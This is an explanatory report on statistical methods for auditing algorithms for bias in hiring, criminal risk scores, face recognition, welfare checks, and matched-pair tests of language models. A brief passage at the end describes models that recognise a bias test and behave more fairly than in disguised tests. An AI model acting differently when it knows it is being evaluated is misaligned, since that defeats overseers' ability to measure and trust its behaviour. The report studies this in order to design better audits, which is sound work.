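| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so 10.62 percent of positions account for 25.87 percent of Black applicants' applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.7 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives 26 percent as a share of applicants rather than applications.

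If the affected positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. The shortfall for Black applicants equals about 7.5 percent of all their applications, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants. So Black applicants must have done relatively well in other positions, or applied more often to positions with high pass rates. Full reversals like job 2 in the example above were rare, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

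Gender made little difference by itself, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men. The results were starker when gender was combined with race, as positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8 percent of Black women's applications. Part of that increase comes from comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate, because the highest rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest rate among a few large ones.

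The company's earlier analysis had found no disparity that would draw legal scrutiny, and the Northeastern researchers had confirmed that Pymetrics constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. These results can all be true because the earlier analysis pooled its applications, and a model that avoids adverse impact in a developer's test sample can still produce it among the people who apply for a particular job.

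### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing hundreds of positions is almost certain to produce some false alarms. If the models had treated Black applicants exactly like the most selected group in all 772 positions, a 5 percent significance test would still produce about 39 significant gaps on average, in one direction or the other.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags. Each position has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. A tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i ÷ m. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that position and every position with a smaller p-value.

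For example, suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.045, 0.048 and 0.30. An uncorrected test with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the first four. The corrected thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and only the first two p-values are below theirs.

In the Pymetrics data, the correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6 percent) to 82 (10.62 percent). The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the problem is. An investigator who had already chosen one employer and one job would not need the correction. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. But an agency that chose from the uncorrected list would investigate some employers whose disparities were due to chance.

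### Limits of the Pymetrics data

Only 40.2 percent of applicants had a recorded race, partly because employers decide whether Pymetrics may ask. The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The 10.62 percent is therefore a share of the 772 positions they could test, fewer than half of all positions. The researchers expect their results to understate the problem. The results almost certainly understate the number of people affected, but the percentage could be higher or lower in the untested positions.

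Many of the jobs may also fall outside American law, and for those the four-fifths rule is only a convenient benchmark. Among applicants who gave a country, about 35 percent were in the United States, and the most common city was London.

The data end in 2022, the year Harver acquired Pymetrics, so they cannot show how the current product behaves. Harver did not respond to questions for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* tells applicants that an outside firm audits the tool every year under New York City law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, guidance on that law appears to let auditors combine data from different employers.

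The study also covers only one step in hiring. The EEOC's guidelines apply first to the whole selection process for a job, but nobody outside the employers knows whom they eventually hired. The researchers did not compare the models with the recruiters or tests they replaced, so the data cannot show whether the tools increased, reproduced or reduced employers' existing disparities. Stanford HAI nevertheless claims in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias".

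### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Selection rates for one position at a time miss another possible harm. If many employers buy from one vendor, the same person may be turned down everywhere. Some repeated rejection is inevitable, so the researchers needed a baseline. They calculated how often it would happen if each decision were independent of the others. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the probability of rejection by all of them is:

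(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If every position rejected people at that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people with four applications and 0.02 percent of people with ten would receive no recommendations. The observed figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. The study used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and the observed share of people with no recommendations still exceeded it for every number of applications. Only 522 people had ten applications, so 4 percent is about 21 people.

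Shared models explain little of this. Employers shared 42 models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. A more likely reason is that Pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different models weigh the same results, often in similar ways. Two employers using Pymetrics get the same score only if they share a model, not in every case, as Lichtenberg claims.

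The researchers attribute the excess to dependence on a single vendor, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measure the excess against what independent decisions would produce, yet careful employers who never shared a tool would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, and the study has no measure of candidates' quality. People who keep getting rejected may also keep applying, which would raise the share of unsuccessful candidates among those with ten applications.

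For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of repeated rejection closely matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for employers to agree on. The result therefore does not show that employers with separate screening methods would make independent decisions about real applicants.

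A simulation deals with one of these problems, the effect of who kept applying, by giving each person a score from every model. At the researchers' request, Pymetrics ran the stored results of a random sample of applicants through its models, which gave usable scores for 939 people on 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random from those that each person might plausibly have encountered. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent, so the decisions are clearly correlated. Whether this correlation is unfair depends on whether the games measure anything that matters for the jobs.

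### Differences in qualification

The main objection to comparing selection rates is that a fair procedure will produce unequal rates if a larger share of one group's applicants are qualified for the job. Forcing the rates to match would then mean treating equally qualified people differently.

Under the EEOC's guidelines, unequal selection rates are enough to require an employer to validate its procedure, for example with data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. If another procedure is about equally valid and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. Whether employers should bear this burden is now in dispute. The Justice Department argues that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing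 the guidelines.

This objection has not been settled for Pymetrics. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of the models' accuracy, and they do not claim that any employer broke the law. There is still reason for doubt, because the models are trained to identify people who play like current employees, which is not the same as identifying people who would do the job well. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that those workforces "likely aren't very diverse to begin with". Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, though the study has no causal evidence for this. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it more cautiously.

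A tester who has data on qualifications can compare selection rates among people with the same qualifications, which statisticians call conditioning. Suppose 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for a lorry-driving job hold the right licence. An algorithm passes half of the licence holders in each group and nobody else. The selection rates are 30 percent for White applicants and 20 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Among licence holders, both rates are 50 percent and the ratio is 1. The job requires the licence, so the licence is a legitimate explanation for the gap.

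Now suppose every number stays the same, but the licence is replaced with a top rating from a previous manager. Suppose also that 60 people in each group are good at the job, and managers gave top ratings to all 60 of the good White workers but only 40 of the good Black workers. Among people with top ratings, the algorithm still passes 50 percent of each group, so conditioning on the rating makes the gap disappear. Among people who are good at the job, it passes 30 of 60 White workers and 20 of 60 Black workers, so the ratio is again 0.67. The algorithm has reproduced the managers' bias, but it appears fair when the test conditions on their ratings.

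The calculation is identical in both cases, so a tester cannot choose which factors to condition on from statistics alone. The tester also needs evidence about how each factor came to differ between the groups. In the American health-care case, comparing patients with the same expected costs would have concealed the bias, because unequal access to care had already lowered Black patients' costs. Adding more factors can also hide bias, because a long list can include proxies for group membership, such as a school or a postcode, and conditioning on these removes part of the disparity the tester is looking for.

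A sensible report gives the raw ratio of selection rates first, then adjusts for one factor at a time and explains why the job requires each. If a single factor removes most of the gap, that factor needs its own validation. To get the data for this, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, as a lender might approve a few loans at random. This works only if the employer has a better measure of performance than a biased manager's ratings.

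## Comparing errors and scores between groups

A tester who knows how cases turned out can compare how often an algorithm was wrong about each group, and in which direction. Selection rates do not show whether the algorithm was right about the people it selected.

### The table of right and wrong predictions

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
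| Predicted outcome true | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Predicted outcome not true | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A tester fills in this table for each group and calculates three rates from the counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | The chance of a flag for someone who should not have one |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | The chance of no flag for someone who should have one |
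| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | The chance that a flag is right |

The false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants who are flagged, is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. If there are 1,000 honest claimants and a model flags 10 of them along with 10 dishonest ones, half of its flags are wrong but its false positive rate is 1 percent.

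All three rates depend on the cutoff for a flag. Calibration instead compares outcomes among people with the same score. If 60 percent of the men who score 7 go on to reoffend, 60 percent of the women who score 7 should too. Precision can still differ between groups when scores are calibrated, because one group's flagged members may score further above the cutoff than another's.

### The COMPAS dispute

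The best-known argument over these measures began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It also searched public records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a flag.

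| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as White defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the fair comparison was precision, which was similar for both groups. Both calculations are correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had similar precision at cutoffs like ProPublica's, but found that its error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

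*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its datasets on reoffending within two years, which inflates the base rates and precision. The error does not distort the false positive and false negative rates, because each covers only people with the same outcome. New arrests are also a flawed proxy for new crimes, because they reflect police decisions about whom to arrest.

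The dispute over race drew attention away from a clearer disparity between men and women. Among defendants COMPAS labelled high risk, 61.2 percent of men but only 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the measures conflict

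Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, so the predicted outcome is true for pN people. The algorithm flags a share of them equal to 1 − FNR, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is not true gives Chouldechova's formula:

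FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and suppose that both have a precision of 70 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent. The algorithm wrongly flags 150 of the 500 negatives in the first group (30 percent) and 90 of the 700 negatives in the second (about 13 percent).

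| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome true | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| Outcome not true | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A developer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating another gap between the groups. Raising group B's rate to 30 percent would produce 210 false flags and cut the group's precision to 50 percent. Lowering group A's rate to 12.9 percent while keeping its precision unchanged would make the algorithm miss 350 of the 500 people it should flag, up from 150.

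In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been about 27 percent, far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. Northpointe could not have closed this gap through better programming unless it made the predictions much more accurate.

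Chouldechova proved that if base rates differ between groups, an algorithm with the same precision for each group cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each. The exception is an algorithm that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero for every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, which needs no cutoff. They set three conditions:

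1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so 30 percent of the people given a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the algorithm predicts perfectly. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of everyone else. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, so y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If two groups have the same x but different p, their y must differ unless prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. With x = 0.7 and the base rates from the example above, y is 0.30 and 0.129, matching the earlier figures.

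Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software, so it isn't a reason to prefer people to algorithms.

### Choosing a measure by who bears the error

A tester usually cannot demand equality on every measure, so it helps to ask who each kind of mistake hurts. When a flag leads to a punishment or an intrusive check, the false positive rate describes the risk to innocent people. Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in this rate into extra time served. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, the 21-point gap in Broward would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants who would not.

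When a flag brings help, such as a nurse for a very sick patient, the false negative rate matters more, because the people harmed are those the algorithm missed. Precision matters most to the staff who act on the flags. If it is lower for one group, they have a reason to take that group's flags less seriously, which would bring group membership back into the decision.

False positives and false negatives often harm different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in criminal justice costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Such estimates favour a low cutoff, which protects future victims but harms defendants who would not have reoffended. More of those defendants will come from the group with the higher recorded risk.

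The selective labels problem also limits the choice of metric. A welfare agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate precision, but not the false positive or false negative rate.

Some statisticians object to using error rates at all, because the rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the algorithm. Suppose scores match everyone's true risk exactly and a court detains anyone above 50 percent. In group A, half the people have a 60 percent risk and half have a 20 percent risk. In group B, everyone has a 40 percent risk. The base rate is 40 percent in both groups, and the court treats equal risks equally. Yet of every 1,000 people in group A, 600 would not reoffend and the court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In group B the rate is zero, because the court detains no one. To even out the rates, the court would have to release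 people in group A who are more dangerous than people it detains in group B.

This is a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of bias. But calibration has a weakness too, because the spread of scores depends partly on what data the developer collected. Suppose group B really has the same mix of 60 and 20 percent risks, but the developer lacks the data to tell the two kinds of borrower apart. Scores would still be calibrated if everyone in group B got 40 percent. A lender that refused anyone with a score above 30 percent would then turn away all of group B, including the half whose risk of default is only 20 percent.

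One way to look for bias is to check how well the scores rank people within each group. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked 62.5 percent of pairs of White defendants and 62.3 percent of pairs of Black defendants. Its rankings were mediocre, and about equally accurate for both groups.

### Face recognition

Testing face recognition is simpler in one respect, because a tester can know for certain whether two photos show the same person. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made testing by subgroup prominent. It examined commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, a gap that did not show in a single accuracy figure for everyone.

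Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests identification, and its *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes two errors. A false non-match occurs when software fails to link two photos of the same person, usually because of poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin. A false match occurs when software links photos of two different people. This happens even with excellent photos, for example because the training data contained too few faces from a group. Better cameras would therefore do little to reduce differences between groups in false match rates.

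NIST compares false match rates across 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It lists several summary measures because they can give different results. Suppose one program's rates for four groups are 1, 1, 1 and 10 per 100,000 comparisons, and another's are 1, 4, 7 and 10. The worst rate is ten times the best in both, but it is 3.1 times the average for the first program and 1.8 times for the second. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single metric reliable for assessing demographic bias.

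Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the best-performing programs had changed in NIST's latest results but that disparities between groups remained. These disparities vary a great deal between products, however. In 2019, NIST found that the most equitable programs for searching a database were also among the most accurate.

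The cutoff for counting a photo as a match matters as much as the choice of product. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photos for matches to a suspect. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the system at a low cutoff, searches produced false positives for 0.04 percent of White subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. At those rates, 10,000 searches for White people who are not in the database would produce 4 false positives, and the same number of searches for Black people who are not in it would produce 550.

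A low cutoff gives detectives more leads, but the false ones harm innocent people. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that London's live face recognition, a separate system, showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at a cutoff of 0.6 or above.

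Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has since bought a replacement for the database search, which it says has "no statistically significant bias". How reassuring that is depends on the size of the test. If the true false positive rates were 0.1 percent for one group and 0.3 percent for another, 1,000 searches per group would produce about one false alarm in the first and three in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

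### Amsterdam's welfare-check model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is unusually well documented, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and ran the newsroom's tests on real applicants' data. Caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the childcare benefits affair, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

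Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

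| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by the last measure and worse for non-Dutch applicants by the others, though the city's chosen measure makes the latter gap look smaller than the false positive rate does (a ratio of 1.3 compared with 1.7). The figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in this dataset had done nothing that warranted investigation, compared with 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants, so the wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants fell on a smaller proportion of blameless people. One practical advantage of the false positive share is that a city can calculate it without investigating anyone the model did not flag.

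The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the model's bias did not simply come from theirs.

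To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases were labeled "worth investigating". If each of the 60 non-Western cases counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the labeled and unlabeled cases both total about 50. For Western cases, the 40 labeled cases count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83, which gives the same even split. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to use other inputs as a proxy for nationality.

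This worked on the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as the theorems would suggest. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city nevertheless claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

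In the 2023 live pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications and the bias reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. However, the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam describes fewer false positives than under the old method and an inconclusive analysis of bias.

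The cutoff probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries, so a cutoff suited to the training data would flag too many ordinary applicants. The cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction, but chance might. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. The z-test for selection rates gives 1.4, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

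Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. Members of the project team wanted another 12 months of testing. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the experiment since March 2022, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city returned to relying on its caseworkers, though its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

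Stopping was defensible because the model had shown no clear benefit to justify the risk. But the caseworkers had already failed to meet the standard of certainty that a process does not discriminate.

Good results on test data show how a model treats the people in that data, at that cutoff and with those labels. Amsterdam's trial on past applications was sensible because it exposed a serious bias before it harmed anyone. After reweighting, the city could have repeated the trial on new applications and left a random share of live cases to caseworkers. Instead, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers completely during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The pilot was also too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 12.2 percent, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as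 many applications as it screened.

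## Testing with matched cases that differ only in group

In a matched-pair test, the tester writes two applications that are identical except for a signal of group, such as the name at the top. If one succeeds and the other fails, the applicants' qualifications cannot be the reason. Because the tester writes the cases, the test needs no record of how cases turned out and no data on real applicants' qualifications.

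Economists used the method on employers before anyone applied it to language models. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, giving some of them names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the White names received 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran the much larger experiment that the Pymetrics researchers used for comparison. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a gap of 1.6 points in that experiment after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.1.

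A recruiter would notice two identical résumés, but a language model can process each request without access to earlier ones, so a tester can submit the same text thousands of times and change only the name.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a set of base cases, which should include many borderline ones, because a name is unlikely to change the result for an applicant who is obviously strong or obviously weak. Each group's names also have to appear on equally good cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that one of their side tests failed to do this. Their schedule happened to put Black-coded names on weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications under different names, the penalty shrank to 0.01.

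A test that uses names to signal group needs more than one name per group, because models can react to a particular name. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and used two names for White men. One model, Gemma 3, rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the test would have suggested a small bias against them.

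The prompt should match the one the organisation will use. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager, gave it a real job advertisement and one candidate's profile, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

Testers need to repeat prompts because many models give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews measured this "noise floor" by sending identical prompts again. When names signaled the patient's group, one model, Ministral 3, changed its decision on prescribing a strong opioid in 16.0 percent of these repeats. It changed its decision in 18.9 percent of cases when the patient's name changed, so most of those changes would probably have happened even with the same name.

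Finally, the tester should show that the test can find a bias. One way is to plant a disparity of known size in the results and check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis detected planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 places, estimating them at 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 places at 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so it could not reliably detect a disparity that small.

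Planting a disparity checks the statistics, but not whether the task allows a model to show bias. In Young and Matthews's pilot, each case stated the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those models could not have shown a racial difference in pain ratings, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the cases in the main study.

### McNemar's test

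Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer reveal nothing about which group the model favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that disagree. Let b be the number in which only the White-coded name succeeds, and c the number in which only the Black-coded name does. The statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. In 953 pairs, only the White-coded name succeeded, and in 443, only the Black-coded name did. If names made no difference, about 698 of these 1,396 disagreements would go each way. The test statistic is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

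The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Each job advertisement supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole advertisements. This gave a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Matching makes the test more sensitive. With the same selection rates and numbers, the two-sample z-test for unrelated applicants would give a z of about 8. The square root of McNemar's statistic, which is on the same scale, is 13.6.

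Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap found among human employers. The gaps are roughly similar in percentage points, but the model approved about 91 percent of applicants, so White-coded names received only about 2 percent more callbacks than Black-coded names, compared with 50 percent more from employers in Boston and Chicago. The relative gap in rejections was larger, with the model rejecting Black-coded names about a quarter more often.

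### Two large audits of hiring decisions

Gao and colleagues tested 13 later models the same way, and none significantly favoured White-coded names. Results from six of the 14 models show the range. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded names.

| Model | Release | Only White-coded name succeeds | Only Black-coded name succeeds | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
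| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

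Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black-coded names. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but those results were not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The remaining four showed no significant gap. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the evidence for a change since 2023 depends on a single old model.

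In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge appeals for charitable aid and found that they favoured minorities when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

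There were 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, three question formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None showed a significant difference after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the estimated gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black-coded names, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour.

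The order of candidates mattered about as much as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a strong order effect in the opposite direction, with four models choosing the better of two résumés far more often when it came second. A tester who always listed one group first could mistake either effect for bias.

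#### How far the results conflict

The difference in sample size is larger than the difference in the number of requests. Vohra and Ravikiran spread their requests over several formats, fields and groups, and used only 12 base profiles in each field. This left 120 Black–White pairs per model for yes-or-no hiring decisions.

Qwen3.5-397B is the only model in both studies. In Gao and colleagues' test, it gave different answers to the two cases in 5.6 percent of pairs. At that rate, 120 pairs would produce about seven disagreements, far too few to reveal a one-point gap. A tester would need about 4,000 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small.

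Changing the name altered hardly any decisions on the 12 profiles, perhaps because few of them were borderline. As a result, pooling the five models gives an interval that seems narrow enough to rule out a one-point gap. That interval provides little evidence about how the models would treat the other applications an employer might receive.

The prompts and models also differed. Gao and colleagues named an employer and a job, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran referred only to "an application under review". The largest gap in Gao and colleagues' data came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, and the newest OpenAI model they tested showed no gap. No one has run both sets of cases and prompts on the same models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

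The two studies' results are more similar than their headline findings suggest. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that was significant only before correction. Both studies' results are compatible with some recent models slightly favouring Black-coded names, and neither shows the preference for White-coded names found in GPT-3.5-turbo.

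### When models recognise the test

A model that detects a bias test may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Showing it several identical applications under different names makes the test obvious. Lukk found that bias was several times larger in disguised tests than in transparent ones, where models overwhelmingly split the money equally.

To disguise their ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran put four profiles of different quality in each request. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every list position. No single request contained a matched set, but across many requests the profiles were equally good for each race.

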